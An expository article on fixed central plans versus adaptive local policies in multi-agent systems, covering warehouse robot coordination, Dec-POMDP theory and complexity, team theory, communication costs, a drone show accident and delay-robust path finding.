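# Fixed central plans and adaptive local behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

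## What is being compared

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment. An agent takes in observations and chooses actions, and may be a robot, a vehicle in a simulation, or a language model that exchanges messages with others. Even agents that share a goal have to coordinate their choices. Two robots that each take the shortest way through a doorway, from opposite sides, will meet in the doorway. A designer can prevent this by planning everyone's actions in advance and giving each agent its part, or by letting the agents adjust to what they observe. Both approaches appear in work on multi-robot planning, swarms, learned policies and teams of language-model agents. Much of that work concerns what happens to the group when conditions differ from those the designer expected.

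### Agents, plans and policies

Warehouses are good examples because some already use hundreds of robots. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes the Kiva system, in which small robots drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to stations where human workers pick out the goods. Each robot is an agent. Roughly, its observations are its position, its sensor readings and the messages it receives, and its actions are to move, turn, wait, lift and set down.

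A fixed plan, or script, for such a warehouse lists every robot's moves and waits, with their times, until the last order of the day. For example, robot 12 leaves cell A4 at 9:00:00, reaches B4 two seconds later, and waits there for one second. The planner finishes the script before execution, the period in which the agents act, and nothing that happens during execution changes it.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. An example is "If the next cell on the route is free, enter it; if another robot is there, wait three seconds and then look for a way round." Engineers may write a policy months before the warehouse opens, just as they might a script, but the robot's actions are decided only during operation. Nobody can work out from the rule alone where robot 12 will be at 9:05, because that depends on which robots it meets. Overall outcomes, such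 as the day's total deliveries, may still be easy to forecast. Mathematically, a script is the limiting case of a policy, in which the next action depends only on the time. Plans with branches for foreseen accidents lie between the two.

### Who decides, and when

The contrast between central planning and local adaptation contains two questions. The first is whether a single decision-maker decides for the whole group or each agent decides for itself from its own information. The second is whether the decision becomes final before execution or only during it.

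The literature has separate terms for who makes decisions and when they make them. In *Reactivity and Deliberation*, a survey of multi-robot systems, Iocchi, Nardi and Salerno define a centralised system as one in which a leader organises the work of the other robots, and a distributed system as one in which the robots decide autonomously, without a leader. Neither definition depends on timing, so a leader who gives orders minute by minute is as central as one who hands out a timetable at the start. In *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning*, desJardins, Durfee and colleagues (1999) call planning distributed when several planners share it, and continual when it alternates with execution, so that the planners can revise a plan after the situation changes or an action fails.

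Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

| | Final before execution | Open during execution |
|---|---|---|
| **A centre decides** | A choreographed drone show | A dispatcher who replans |
| **Each agent decides** | Robots that divide up roles once and then follow their own timetables | Robots that react to their neighbours |

In the pure form of a choreographed drone show, a designer computes a timed path for every drone, checks that no two paths come too close, and loads the paths before take-off. A drone that meets a gust steers back towards its path, but the path does not change. If a drone drops out, its point of light is missing for the rest of the show, because no other drone is instructed to fill the gap.

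A dispatcher also plans for everybody, but keeps updating the plan. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of this kind for robots that keep receiving new destinations. The program computes paths for all the robots together, and guarantees that they are collision-free only for the next *w* timesteps. The robots follow these paths for *h* timesteps, where *h* is no larger than *w*, and then the program computes new paths from their current positions. If *w* is 20 and *h* is 5, for example, the program normally replaces the last 15 collision-free steps of each plan before any robot reaches them. In simulation, the method handled up to 1,000 robots. Earlier attempts to solve the whole problem in advance, with every destination known at the start, had reached 20 robots with about four destinations each, according to the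 paper.

Later warehouse systems still replan centrally. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) keeps the rolling horizon and adds a neural network that sets the order in which robots are given paths. Amazon's DeepFleet, a system for coordinating about a million warehouse robots, constantly recalculates routes that older systems fixed, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's new DeepFleet mode helps robots deliver your packages even faster*. In Digital Commerce 360 (2025), an Amazon vice president compares it to traffic management for a congested city. Both descriptions come from Amazon, and neither specifies how much each robot decides for itself.

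The lower left corner of the table covers systems whose agents decide locally but in advance. It is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that local decisions are also made late. In a small warehouse, for example, the robots might divide the aisles among themselves in the morning. Before work starts, each robot writes a timetable for its own aisles, which it then follows all day without regard to the others. The timetables fit together only because no two robots share an aisle. de Weerdt and Clement (2009), in *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems*, describe a similar case in freight transport, where several firms carry a package over successive legs of its journey. Each firm insists on planning its own leg, so the firms need restrictions set beforehand to ensure that whatever plans they make will fit together without replanning. In the warehouse, a robot that breaks down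 at noon leaves its aisles unserved until evening, which is the same kind of failure as the missing light in the centrally planned drone show.

Robots that react to their neighbours do not depend on a timetable. Each one heads for its destination, slows down when another comes near and gives way to the right. These rules are set in advance, much like the traffic rules that de Weerdt and Clement give as an example of coordination before planning, and they limit the robots' choices without fully determining them. If a robot breaks down, the others drive around it as they would any other obstacle. However, nobody has checked whether forty robots that all give way to the right will ever get out of a crowded junction.

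Most working systems involve many decisions, so they do not fit in one cell. De Weerdt and Clement split multi-agent planning into five phases (allocating goals, refining them into subtasks, scheduling, communicating to resolve conflicts, and executing) and note that one or more agents may carry out each phase. In the Kiva warehouses, a central program called the Job Manager chooses which robot brings which shelf to which station. Each robot's software agent then plans the robot's path with a standard shortest-path search and chooses the order of its stops when several stations need the same shelf. The central assignments and the local routes can both change while the warehouse runs.

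Wurman and colleagues considered treating the whole warehouse floor as one optimisation problem, but rejected the idea because an optimised solution would probably be fragile. Orders come in all day, customers reshuffle them to match truck departures, and human pickers take unpredictable amounts of time. At one site, an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the floor. Staff blocked off the area in the software, the robots took other routes, and the workers kept filling orders. The system could adapt because it made decisions late, though a central program still made the assignments.

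Arguments about "centralised" systems nevertheless tend to compare the drone show with the reacting robots, which sit in opposite corners of the table. Because these differ in both respects, we can't tell which one caused a difference in performance. *A Hybrid Dynamic Task Allocation Approach*, a paper on sharing out tasks among robots, claims that centralised approaches are unsuitable for dynamic, unknown environments where unforeseeable events may occur. This seems right for systems that follow a script, but it is much too strong for centralised systems in general, because warehouse planners take in unforeseen destinations every few timesteps.

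A stronger argument against central control concerns information. Centralised robot teams depend heavily on communication, as Iocchi and colleagues note, so a communication failure can make the whole team fail. The mission can also fail if the leader breaks down, unless the design lets another robot take over. A central planner that receives no information from its robots cannot replan for them, however fast its computer. A test that only delayed a few robots in a scripted system would not reveal this weakness. Comparing the script with the dispatcher would show the effect of timing, and comparing the dispatcher with the reacting robots would show the effect of who decides.

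### Planning against reaction in the 1980s

The two questions may have become confused with each other through the history of single robots. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved through a few rooms and pushed boxes. Its planner was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS represents an action by the conditions that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action makes true or false. To push a box from room 1 to room 2, for example, the robot must be next to the box and the door must be open; afterwards the box is in room 2 and no longer in room 1. Given a description of the current state and a goal, STRIPS searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. This sequence is a script that works as long as the description is accurate and only the robot changes the world.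 Shakey's builders knew this, and a separate program checked the plan against the world during execution and could call for a new one. Work in this tradition, called classical planning, grew substantially, and Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) reviewed more than 30 years of planning research.

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the whole sequence of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. He argued that building a model of the world was slow and error-prone, and that the world changed while the robot computed. His subsumption architecture replaced the central model and planner with layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. All the layers ran at once, and higher ones could override lower ones. These robots responded quickly but could get stuck in places that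 a little foresight would have avoided. De Weerdt and Clement compare a reactive agent to a traveller with a compass and a planning agent to one with a map. The map usually gives the shorter route because it shows impassable rivers, but the compass does at least as well where no maps exist, as on Mars. Hybrid designs, with a planner above and reactive behaviours below, soon followed. Brooks had replaced one planner with many small controllers and had also moved the choice of action to the moment of acting. Anyone who applied his contrast to teams of robots would have carried over both changes together.

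### Perturbations

A perturbation is any departure from the conditions assumed in the design. Researchers who train agents by trial and error commonly sort perturbations by whether they affect an agent's observations, its actions or its environment. A robot that misreads its position has a false observation. If its wheel slips when it tries to turn left, the perturbation affects its action. A load that is heavier than expected or a cherry picker standing in the aisle is a change in the environment.

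Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test 13 perturbations built on this scheme. Six affect observations: random noise, a worst-case attack computed step by step, and a learned attack, each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. Six similarly affect actions, by blending an agent's policy with a random or hostile one. The last varies physical quantities such as mass and velocity and takes the worst result. Whether a perturbation is spread across all agents or concentrated on one matters particularly for groups, because teammates may be able to compensate for one bad member.

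That list omits some very common problems, such as agents dropping out, messages failing to arrive and customers changing what they want. Iocchi and colleagues say a robot team should adapt to changes in its mission and membership as well as in its environment. Language-model agents also face tool failures, such as a search service returning an error or an outdated page. Delays are especially damaging to timed plans, because a robot that does everything correctly but ten seconds late may be standing where the plan has already sent another robot.

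### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how much performance a system keeps during a perturbation. Resilience is how well performance recovers from the disturbed state after the perturbation ends. Usage varies a good deal. Iocchi and colleagues call a team robust if it is both adaptive and fault-tolerant, and many papers on learned policies use the two words as synonyms. Li, Mao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a city's power grid after an earthquake. Robustness is the share of the supply that stays on, and resilience is the grid's ability to stabilise and resume service. The formulas below come from their large study of learned policies.

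Both definitions start from the expected return, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning. Let *r<sub>t</sub>* be the reward that the group earns at timestep *t*, for example the number of deliveries. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The joint policy π covers all the agents, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, drawn from a distribution ρ<sub>0</sub>. A perturbation *u* comes from a set *U* of possible ones. The return from timestep *k* onwards is the discounted sum

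$$G_k=\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{k+1}r_{k+1}+\gamma^{k+2}r_{k+2}+\dots$$

Robustness is then the average return from the start when the perturbation is active throughout:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\operatorname{E}\big[\,G_0 \;\big|\; \pi,\ s_0\sim\rho_0,\ u\text{ active}\,\big]$$

For resilience the sum starts at the moment *t<sub>u</sub>*, in a state *s<sub>u</sub>* that the perturbation has left behind (ρ<sub>*u*</sub> is the distribution of such states), and from then on the group acts undisturbed:

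$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\operatorname{E}\big[\,G_{t_u} \;\big|\; \pi,\ s_u\sim\rho_u,\ u\text{ over}\,\big]$$

Both formulas also average over the perturbations in *U*. The first counts rewards the group collects while *u* is still acting, and the second counts rewards collected after *u* has ended, starting from the state it left behind. Both formulas yield totals, so a system that performs better without perturbations also tends to score higher on each. Dividing by the undisturbed return gives the share of performance the system keeps or regains.

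An invented example shows how the two can differ. Two warehouses each make 100 deliveries an hour until a fault corrupts the robots' position readings for three hours. In warehouse A, the robots follow a timetable with generous safety margins, and most keep making deliveries. A few end up in the wrong aisles, and the timetable has no step for bringing them back. In warehouse B, a robot stops whenever its readings look doubtful, but a dispatcher makes a new plan from the robots' actual positions as soon as the readings are accurate again.

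| Deliveries per hour | Before the fault | During the fault (3 hours) | First hour after | Every later hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Warehouse B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Without discounting, A makes 240 of a possible 300 deliveries during the fault and B only 90. Over the next four hours, A makes 320 of a possible 400 and B makes 370. A is robust but not resilient, and B is the reverse. B draws level on total deliveries nine hours after the fault ends, so a manager's judgement of the two warehouses would depend on whether they expect such a fault every shift or once a year. A stricter test of resilience would start both warehouses from the same disturbed state, because part of the difference in recovery here comes from the different positions in which the fault left the robots. The permanent loss of a robot is a perturbation that never ends, so there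 is no recovery period to measure and only robustness applies.

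## When reacting locally pays, and when a fixed plan does better

A designer has to choose how a group of agents will behave before anyone can measure how the group copes with a perturbation. A good choice depends on what each agent can observe and what the agents can tell one another. The standard model for this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which the agents share one goal but each sees only part of the situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, an online edition of a conference paper from 2000) defines it by the following parts.

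| Part | Meaning | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states, including a start state | Positions of all robots, shelves and obstacles |
| *A<sub>i</sub>* | The actions open to agent *i* | Move, turn, wait, lift |
| *P* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | How often a wheel slips |
| *R* | The expected reward, which depends on the state and everyone's actions | Deliveries made |
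| *Ω<sub>i</sub>* | The observations agent *i* can receive | Its own position and sensor readings |
| *O* | The probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state | How often a sensor misses an obstacle |
| *T* | The last timestep | The end of the shift |

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and actions. A local policy *π<sub>i</sub>* uses only agent *i*'s own observations, and a joint policy *π* contains one local policy for each agent. Its value *V*(*π*) is here the expected undiscounted return from the start up to timestep *T*.

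Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as centralised planning for distributed agents. One designer works out all the local policies together before execution, and each agent then follows its own policy without consulting anyone.

### Why better information cannot lower the best value

Consider three ways to run the same team. It can follow the best script. It can follow the best local policies. Or it can obey a centre that receives every agent's observations instantly and sends back orders, all at no cost. Whatever the task, the values of the three come in a fixed order:

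$$V_{\text{best script}}\;\le\;V_{\text{best local policies}}\;\le\;V_{\text{best central policy}}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a script is a local policy that ignores observations. The best local policies therefore earn at least as much as the best script.

The right-hand inequality holds because the centre can copy the best local policies. At each timestep, it looks up what agent *i* would have done after agent *i*'s own observations, and orders agent *i* to do it. The actions are the same, so the reward is too, and the best central policy does at least as well.

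*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; originally 2002) proves a more general version of the second step, for teams whose members can send messages. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, a team whose members share everything they know does at least as well as one whose members stay silent, share selectively or lie. This is because each fully informed agent can work out which messages its teammates would have sent under the other arrangement, and act as if it had received only those.

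Either inequality can be an equality. If the start state is known and nothing happens by chance, the designer can compute in advance everything the agents will observe, so a script does as well as reacting locally. If every agent can see the full state, local behaviour can match central control. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a central policy is then trivial to decentralise, because each agent can look up the joint action and perform its own part. The result is the same as long as all the agents use the same policy.

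SMAC is a widely used set of combat scenarios from the computer game StarCraft for training teams of agents. In *SMACv2* (2022), researchers trained some teams whose policies received only the agent's identity number and the timestep, so they could only follow a script. These teams did as well as teams with the usual observations on the easy scenarios and won a fair share of fights on some of the hard ones, but they did significantly worse overall. The researchers concluded that SMAC had too little randomness to require policies that respond to complex observations, which makes a high score on such a benchmark weak evidence that a team adapts.

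Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, report optimal values for several small problems. In one, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and do best by opening the other door together. Over ten timesteps, the best local policies have a value of 15.2 and the best central policy 60.5. In a firefighting problem with five timesteps, the values are −7.07 and −6.98 respectively, so a central controller with perfect communication would add almost nothing.

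### Two robots and two doors

An invented example shows where the gaps come from. Two robots must meet at one of two doors. Meeting at the near door is worth 10, and at the far door 6. If the robots go to different doors, they earn nothing. A pallet blocks the near door with probability *p*, in which case they cannot meet there. Each robot has a sensor that reports "open" or "blocked" and is right with probability 0.9, and the sensors err independently. The robots cannot talk to each other.

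Two scripts are worth considering. Always going to the near door earns 10(1 − *p*) on average, and always going to the far door earns 6. The obvious adaptive rule is for each robot to trust its own sensor, going near if it reports "open" and far if it reports "blocked". When the near door is open, both sensors are right with probability 0.81 and the robots earn 10. Both are wrong with probability 0.01, and the robots meet at the far door for 6. With probability 0.18 the sensors disagree and the robots miss each other. The average is 8.16. When the door is blocked, the robots earn something only if both sensors are right, which gives 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

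$$8.16(1-p)+4.86p=8.16-3.30p$$

This beats both scripts only if *p* is between about 0.275 and 0.655. Outside that range, the robots do better to ignore their sensors. The ordering of values still holds, because the scripts are among the available local policies. The ordering guarantees that having the option to react never hurts a team that uses it optimally, but reacting itself can still hurt.

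At *p* = 0.2, for instance, when a robot's sensor reports "blocked", there is a 69% chance that the pallet is there. A robot working alone would therefore go to the far door. But two robots that both follow this rule earn 7.50 on average, while two that always go to the near door earn 8. The difference is due to miscoordination, a loss that arises when agents make choices that each look sensible alone but work badly together.

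Suppose a centre has one such sensor and sends both robots to the same door. The centre earns 9.6 when the near door is open and 5.4 when that door is blocked, for an average of 9.6 − 4.2*p*.

| Value at sensor accuracy 0.9 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: always near | 9.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Script: always far | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Each robot follows its own sensor | 7.83 | 6.84 | 5.85 |
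| A centre follows one sensor | 9.18 | 7.92 | 6.66 |

The centre beats both scripts for any *p* between about 0.07 and 0.86, a far wider range than for local sensing. Better information cannot explain this, because the centre has one sensor and the robots have two. At *p* = 0.4 the centre earns 1.08 more than local sensing, and all of that lead comes from the 18% of cases in which the robots' readings conflict. In those cases separate robots earn nothing, whereas robots that agreed on either door would earn 6 on average, and 0.18 × 6 = 1.08. Giving the centre the second sensor would add nothing at this *p*, because two conflicting readings cancel out and leave both doors worth 6.

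The robots would earn the same 7.92 without a centre if one could send its reading to the other and both acted on it.

### Whether anyone can find the best policies

The ordering compares the best script with the best local policies, but a designer can use only those they can find, and there are many more local policies than scripts to search through. In the tiger problem, each agent has three actions and two possible observations. Over ten timesteps it can follow 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 different scripts. A local policy must specify an action for each of the 1,023 possible histories of observations, so there are 3<sup>1023</sup> local policies, a number with 489 digits. Algorithms avoid examining most of these, but the effort still grows quickly. Al-Husseini and colleagues report that an exact method took 1 second to find the best local policies for eight timesteps, 6 seconds for nine and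 271 seconds for ten. Finding the best central policy took less than a second for each of these lengths.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. They showed that, for two or more agents, deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least some amount *K* is NEXP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. In the worst case, an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

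The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a set of square tiles, rules about which tiles may be adjacent, and a grid so big that writing down a tiling takes exponential time. In the corresponding team problem, two positions on the grid are chosen at random and each agent is shown one of them. Each agent names a tile for its own position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles break a rule. A further condition fixes the tile in one corner. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so to be sure of losing nothing, both must choose their tiles from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. A centre that saw both positions would have a much easier job, since it would need only two tiles that suit that one pair.

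Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty changes with what the agents observe and whether messages are free.

| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P | P |
| Their combined observations reveal the whole state | NEXP | P |
| Even their combined observations leave some of it hidden | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nothing, so that they follow a script | NP | NP |

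Each problem is complete for the class shown. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Free communication makes planning easier because the team then amounts to one agent with many sensors and actuators. Finding the best script is also easier than finding the best local policies, but Pynadath and Tambe note that a designer who removed every sensor to simplify the problem should expect a lower reward. These are worst-case results, and even a problem in P can be impractical to solve because the number of states may be enormous.

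Some restrictions make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it becomes NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations and the agents' combined observations reveal the state. Giving the agents a definite goal state does not make it easier by itself. The first restriction nearly holds for robots that work in separate aisles, but not if they have to pass through the same junction.

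Designers of larger systems usually settle for approximations, including policies that the agents learn by trial and error, and these can get stuck. Suppose both robots in the two-door example follow their sensors, with *p* = 0.2. Changing only one robot's rule lowers the team's average below 7.50, so a search that improves one rule at a time stops there. It never finds the script, which averages 8, because both robots would have to change at once. An adaptive policy found in practice can therefore do worse than a simple fixed plan without contradicting the theorem.

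### When the model is wrong

All the values so far assume that the designer knows the true probabilities. Suppose dust lowers the sensors' accuracy from 90% to 70% and nobody notices. At *p* = 0.4, robots that follow their own sensors now earn 4.44, while either script still earns 6. Local sensing needs an accuracy of about 84% to beat the scripts at this value of *p*. The centre with one sensor beats them at any accuracy above 50%, and at 70% it earns 6.96. Separate decision-makers need much better sensors because a wrong reading sends one robot to the wrong door and also separates the robots.

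This depends on the sensors erring independently. If fog caused the same errors in both sensors, the robots would make the same mistakes. With identical readings and 90% accuracy, they would earn 7.92, as much as the centre does. Shared errors can therefore be an advantage for robots that cannot communicate, although a centre that combines the readings does better with independent errors, which engineers normally prefer.

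A script can do badly when the world changes. A designer who believes that *p* is 0.1 will choose the near door and expect to earn 9. If pallets become more common and *p* rises to 0.6, this script earns 4, while robots that follow their sensors earn 6.18. In this example, faulty sensors badly affect the robots that follow them but not the script, and the reverse is true of a change in the world. A test that included only one of these perturbations would favour one design for a reason that has little to do with adaptation in general.

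Pynadath and Tambe's analysis also assumes that the model is common knowledge, meaning that all the agents believe it, believe that the others believe it, and so on. In real teams, the agents' beliefs diverge as each collects its own data. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) deals with agents that start planning from different beliefs because they could share only some of their data. The proposed algorithm lets each agent separately compute the same joint sequence of actions. It also estimates how much performance the team loses compared with planning on full information, and the team can use that estimate to decide when to communicate. In simulated fire detection, the method outperformed earlier planners of the same type. However, the agents agree only on a short, fixed sequence of actions, and the researchers leave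 plans that respond to later observations for future work.

### What communication is worth

Economists studied this problem before computer scientists did. Jacob Marschak began the theory of teams with *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) and developed it with Roy Radner in a book published in 1972. In the New Palgrave dictionary, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The members choose their decision rules together in advance, and each member's rule can use only what that member will know. This is a Dec-POMDP with a single round of decisions. Even with one round, the general problem is NP-hard, according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, though Radner found that simple linear rules are optimal for a class of problems with normally distributed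 uncertainties and quadratic costs.

In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) gives an example in which several managers each hold a different material. A factory needs the materials in equal amounts, so anything delivered beyond the smallest contribution is wasted. Each manager knows only their own supply and can put whatever they keep to a less valuable use. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to deliver everything they have, up to a cap that is the same for all.

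In an invented example of how the cap works, two managers each have between 0 and 100 tonnes of a different material, with all amounts equally likely. One tonne of each material makes a product worth 1, and a tonne kept back is worth 0.25. Raising the cap by a tonne adds 1 to output if both managers have more than the cap, and loses 0.25 for each manager who does. The expected gain and loss balance at a cap of 50 tonnes, which earns the team 35.4 on average. If the managers knew each other's supplies, both would deliver the smaller of the two amounts and the team would earn 41.7 on average. A fixed plan must set quantities that both managers can always deliver, and since a supply may be close to zero, it can only ask for zero. The team then earns an average of 25, all from material kept back. The three values come in the same order as before, and they show that exchanging full information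 is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 6.3. Arrow criticises the older literature on decentralised economies for avoiding this trade-off, because it looked for procedures that used little information but still reached the full-information optimum.

Pynadath and Tambe extended team theory to decisions over time and gave each message a cost. In their test case, two helicopters, an escort and a transport, fly over enemy territory with a radar unit somewhere on the route. The escort can destroy the radar. The transport must fly low and at half speed until it knows the radar has been destroyed, which it may notice itself or learn from the escort. They varied both the cost of a message and the transport's chance of noticing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then compared several rules with one under which the escort decides, when it destroys the radar, whether telling the transport is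 worth the cost.

| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Tell if the expected loss from silence exceeds the message's cost (STEAM) | 0.063 or 0.083 | 0.587 |

In STEAM, an earlier method for coordinating teams, an agent multiplies the probability that silence leads to miscoordination by the estimated penalty for miscoordination. It sends the message if the product is larger than the penalty for sending it. The two averages are for a low and a medium estimate of the miscoordination penalty. In the two-door example at *p* = 0.4, the product is 0.18 × 6 = 1.08, so one robot should send its reading to the other whenever the penalty for sending is less than 1.08.

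On average, an escort that always tells the transport it has destroyed the radar does almost exactly as well as one that never does. Always telling does badly when messages carry a high penalty and the transport would probably have noticed anyway, while never telling does badly when the penalty is low and the transport sees little. An exhaustive search over all policies found a better one for conditions where the transport was likely to notice. The escort waited one timestep after destroying the radar, checked whether the transport was still flying slowly, and sent the message only if it was. The average gain over deciding at once was small, at 0.011.

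More recent work often limits communication instead of penalizing it. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) still models the team as a Dec-POMDP, but sets a communication budget for every link between two agents, so the sender must select what is most useful to each receiver. Like the helicopter study, it assumes that messages arrive without errors.

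Links that fail completely are a more serious problem for a centre. In the two-door example at *p* = 0.4, the centre averages 7.92 and separate robots average 6.84. If the centre sometimes loses contact with both robots at once, and they then stand still, its average falls below that of the separate robots when this happens more than 13.6% of the time. If the two links fail independently and a robot without orders stands still, the limit is only about 7% per link, because the meeting fails if either robot is missing.

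Most of this loss comes from standing still. If robots without orders follow their own sensors instead, then at a 20% failure rate the team earns 0.8 × 7.92 + 0.2 × 6.84 = 7.70, well above the 6.84 from purely local sensing. If only one robot loses contact, it acts on its own reading while the other follows the centre's orders. Provided the centre uses a separate sensor, the team then has two independent readings and again averages 6.84, so in this example the arrangement never does worse than purely local sensing. Even a fixed instruction to go to the far door when no orders arrive would yield 7.54 if both links always failed together. If only one failed, that instruction would often send the robots to different doors. Many hierarchies use local rules as a fallback when the upper level sends no orders.

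Al-Husseini and colleagues designed their planning method for unreliable links. Their model specifies how the chance of communicating depends on the state and on the agents' actions, and their algorithm computes central orders for when agents are in contact and local policies for when they are not. They tested it on a simulated medical evacuation, in which aircraft and boats take patients from aid stations to hospitals. Over seven timesteps, the best purely local policies scored 3.27, the mixed policies 6.36 and a centre with perfect links 6.62. The mixed policies therefore achieved about 96% of the centre's score with only intermittent contact, although the planner was given the pattern of contact in advance. Over six timesteps, communication made almost no difference, with all three arrangements scoring between 3.18 and 3.20.

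## Central plans and how they are made to survive delays

A choreographed drone show is one of the closest working examples of a pure script. On 21 December 2024, one went wrong at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives the sequence of events. The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones in a grid on the shore, each weighing about a kilogram. About five did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the wireless network, restarted the whole fleet minutes before the show, and removed two drones that still showed faults. The others rose in uneven layers, moved towards their places in the first picture and ran into each other. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. The crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was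 out of line.

In its final report, published in September 2026, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site, as the radio station WDBO reported in *NTSB* (2026). The centre in the software was about 5 metres off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check any of these settings.

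The perturbation was therefore present before take-off. Moving every path 5 metres sideways would not by itself cause a collision, because the distances between the paths would stay the same. But the drones had to fly from where the crew had put them to paths that began somewhere else, and a designer's proof that no two paths come too close does not cover that initial flight.

The pilot could still have intervened, but he told investigators that he let the show continue because pausing it took several steps and he would then have had to recover drones in mid-air. He had lost control of 43 drones by then, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The rest finished the show and landed normally because their scripted paths did not depend on the missing drones. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, independent checks of the settings and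 larger safety zones. The checks make it more likely that a show starts under the conditions its script assumes, and the larger zones limit the harm if it doesn't, but neither lets the drones themselves respond.

### Planning routes for many robots

Warehouse robots share aisles and junctions, so one late robot can block others that are on schedule. Planning routes for such a group is called multi-agent path finding. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková et al., 2025) represents the map as a graph whose vertices are locations and whose edges are the passages between them. Each robot has a start and a goal, and at every timestep it either waits or moves to a neighbouring location. A solution specifies these actions for every robot, so that no two robots occupy the same location at the same timestep or swap places along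 the same edge.

Planners usually minimise either the makespan, which is the length of the longest plan, or the sum of costs, which is the total length of all the robots' plans. An optimal planner finds a collision-free plan with the lowest possible cost for the map, but this holds only if every robot completes exactly one action per timestep and nothing else enters the map. Finding an optimal plan is NP-hard for many measures of cost. Methods that don't guarantee an optimal plan can plan for thousands of robots (Kottinger, Geft and colleagues, 2023, *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding*).

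Conflict-based search is a prominent optimal method. It first finds the fastest path for each robot, ignoring the others, and then looks for collisions. If robots 1 and 2 would both reach a junction at step 3, the search splits into two branches, one that forbids robot 1 from being there at that step and one that forbids robot 2. In each branch, it recomputes only the path of the newly restricted robot. It always continues from the set of paths with the lowest total travel time found so far, and stops when that set contains no collisions.

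The result is optimal because any collision-free plan must obey at least one of the two restrictions, so the split never discards a valid plan. Further restrictions never reduce the number of steps a branch needs. However, the number of branches can double with each new collision, so the search can take very long on crowded maps. At this junction, both branches add one step. Suppose the search picks the one in which robot 1 crosses at step 3 and robot 2 at step 4.

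### Leaving gaps between robots

This plan has no margin for delay. If robot 1 runs one step late and both robots keep to the clock, they collide in the junction at step 4.

One remedy is a *k*-robust plan, which stays free of collisions even if any number of robots each run up to *k* steps late. When two robots use the same location, the second must arrive at least *k* + 1 steps after the first. A 1-robust plan therefore has robot 2 reach the junction at step 5. If robot 1 is one step late, it occupies the junction at step 4 and has left when robot 2 arrives. If it is two steps late, the robots collide at step 5. A 2-robust plan would prevent this by delaying robot 2's arrival to step 6.

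The margin makes robot 2 arrive later every time, even when robot 1 is punctual, and a busy warehouse has many crossings. The margin also has to cover a robot's total delay. A robot that loses one step in the first aisle and another in the second, and cannot catch up, has used up the margin of a 2-robust plan. Kottinger and colleagues criticise robust planning because it takes a lot of computation and is too conservative.

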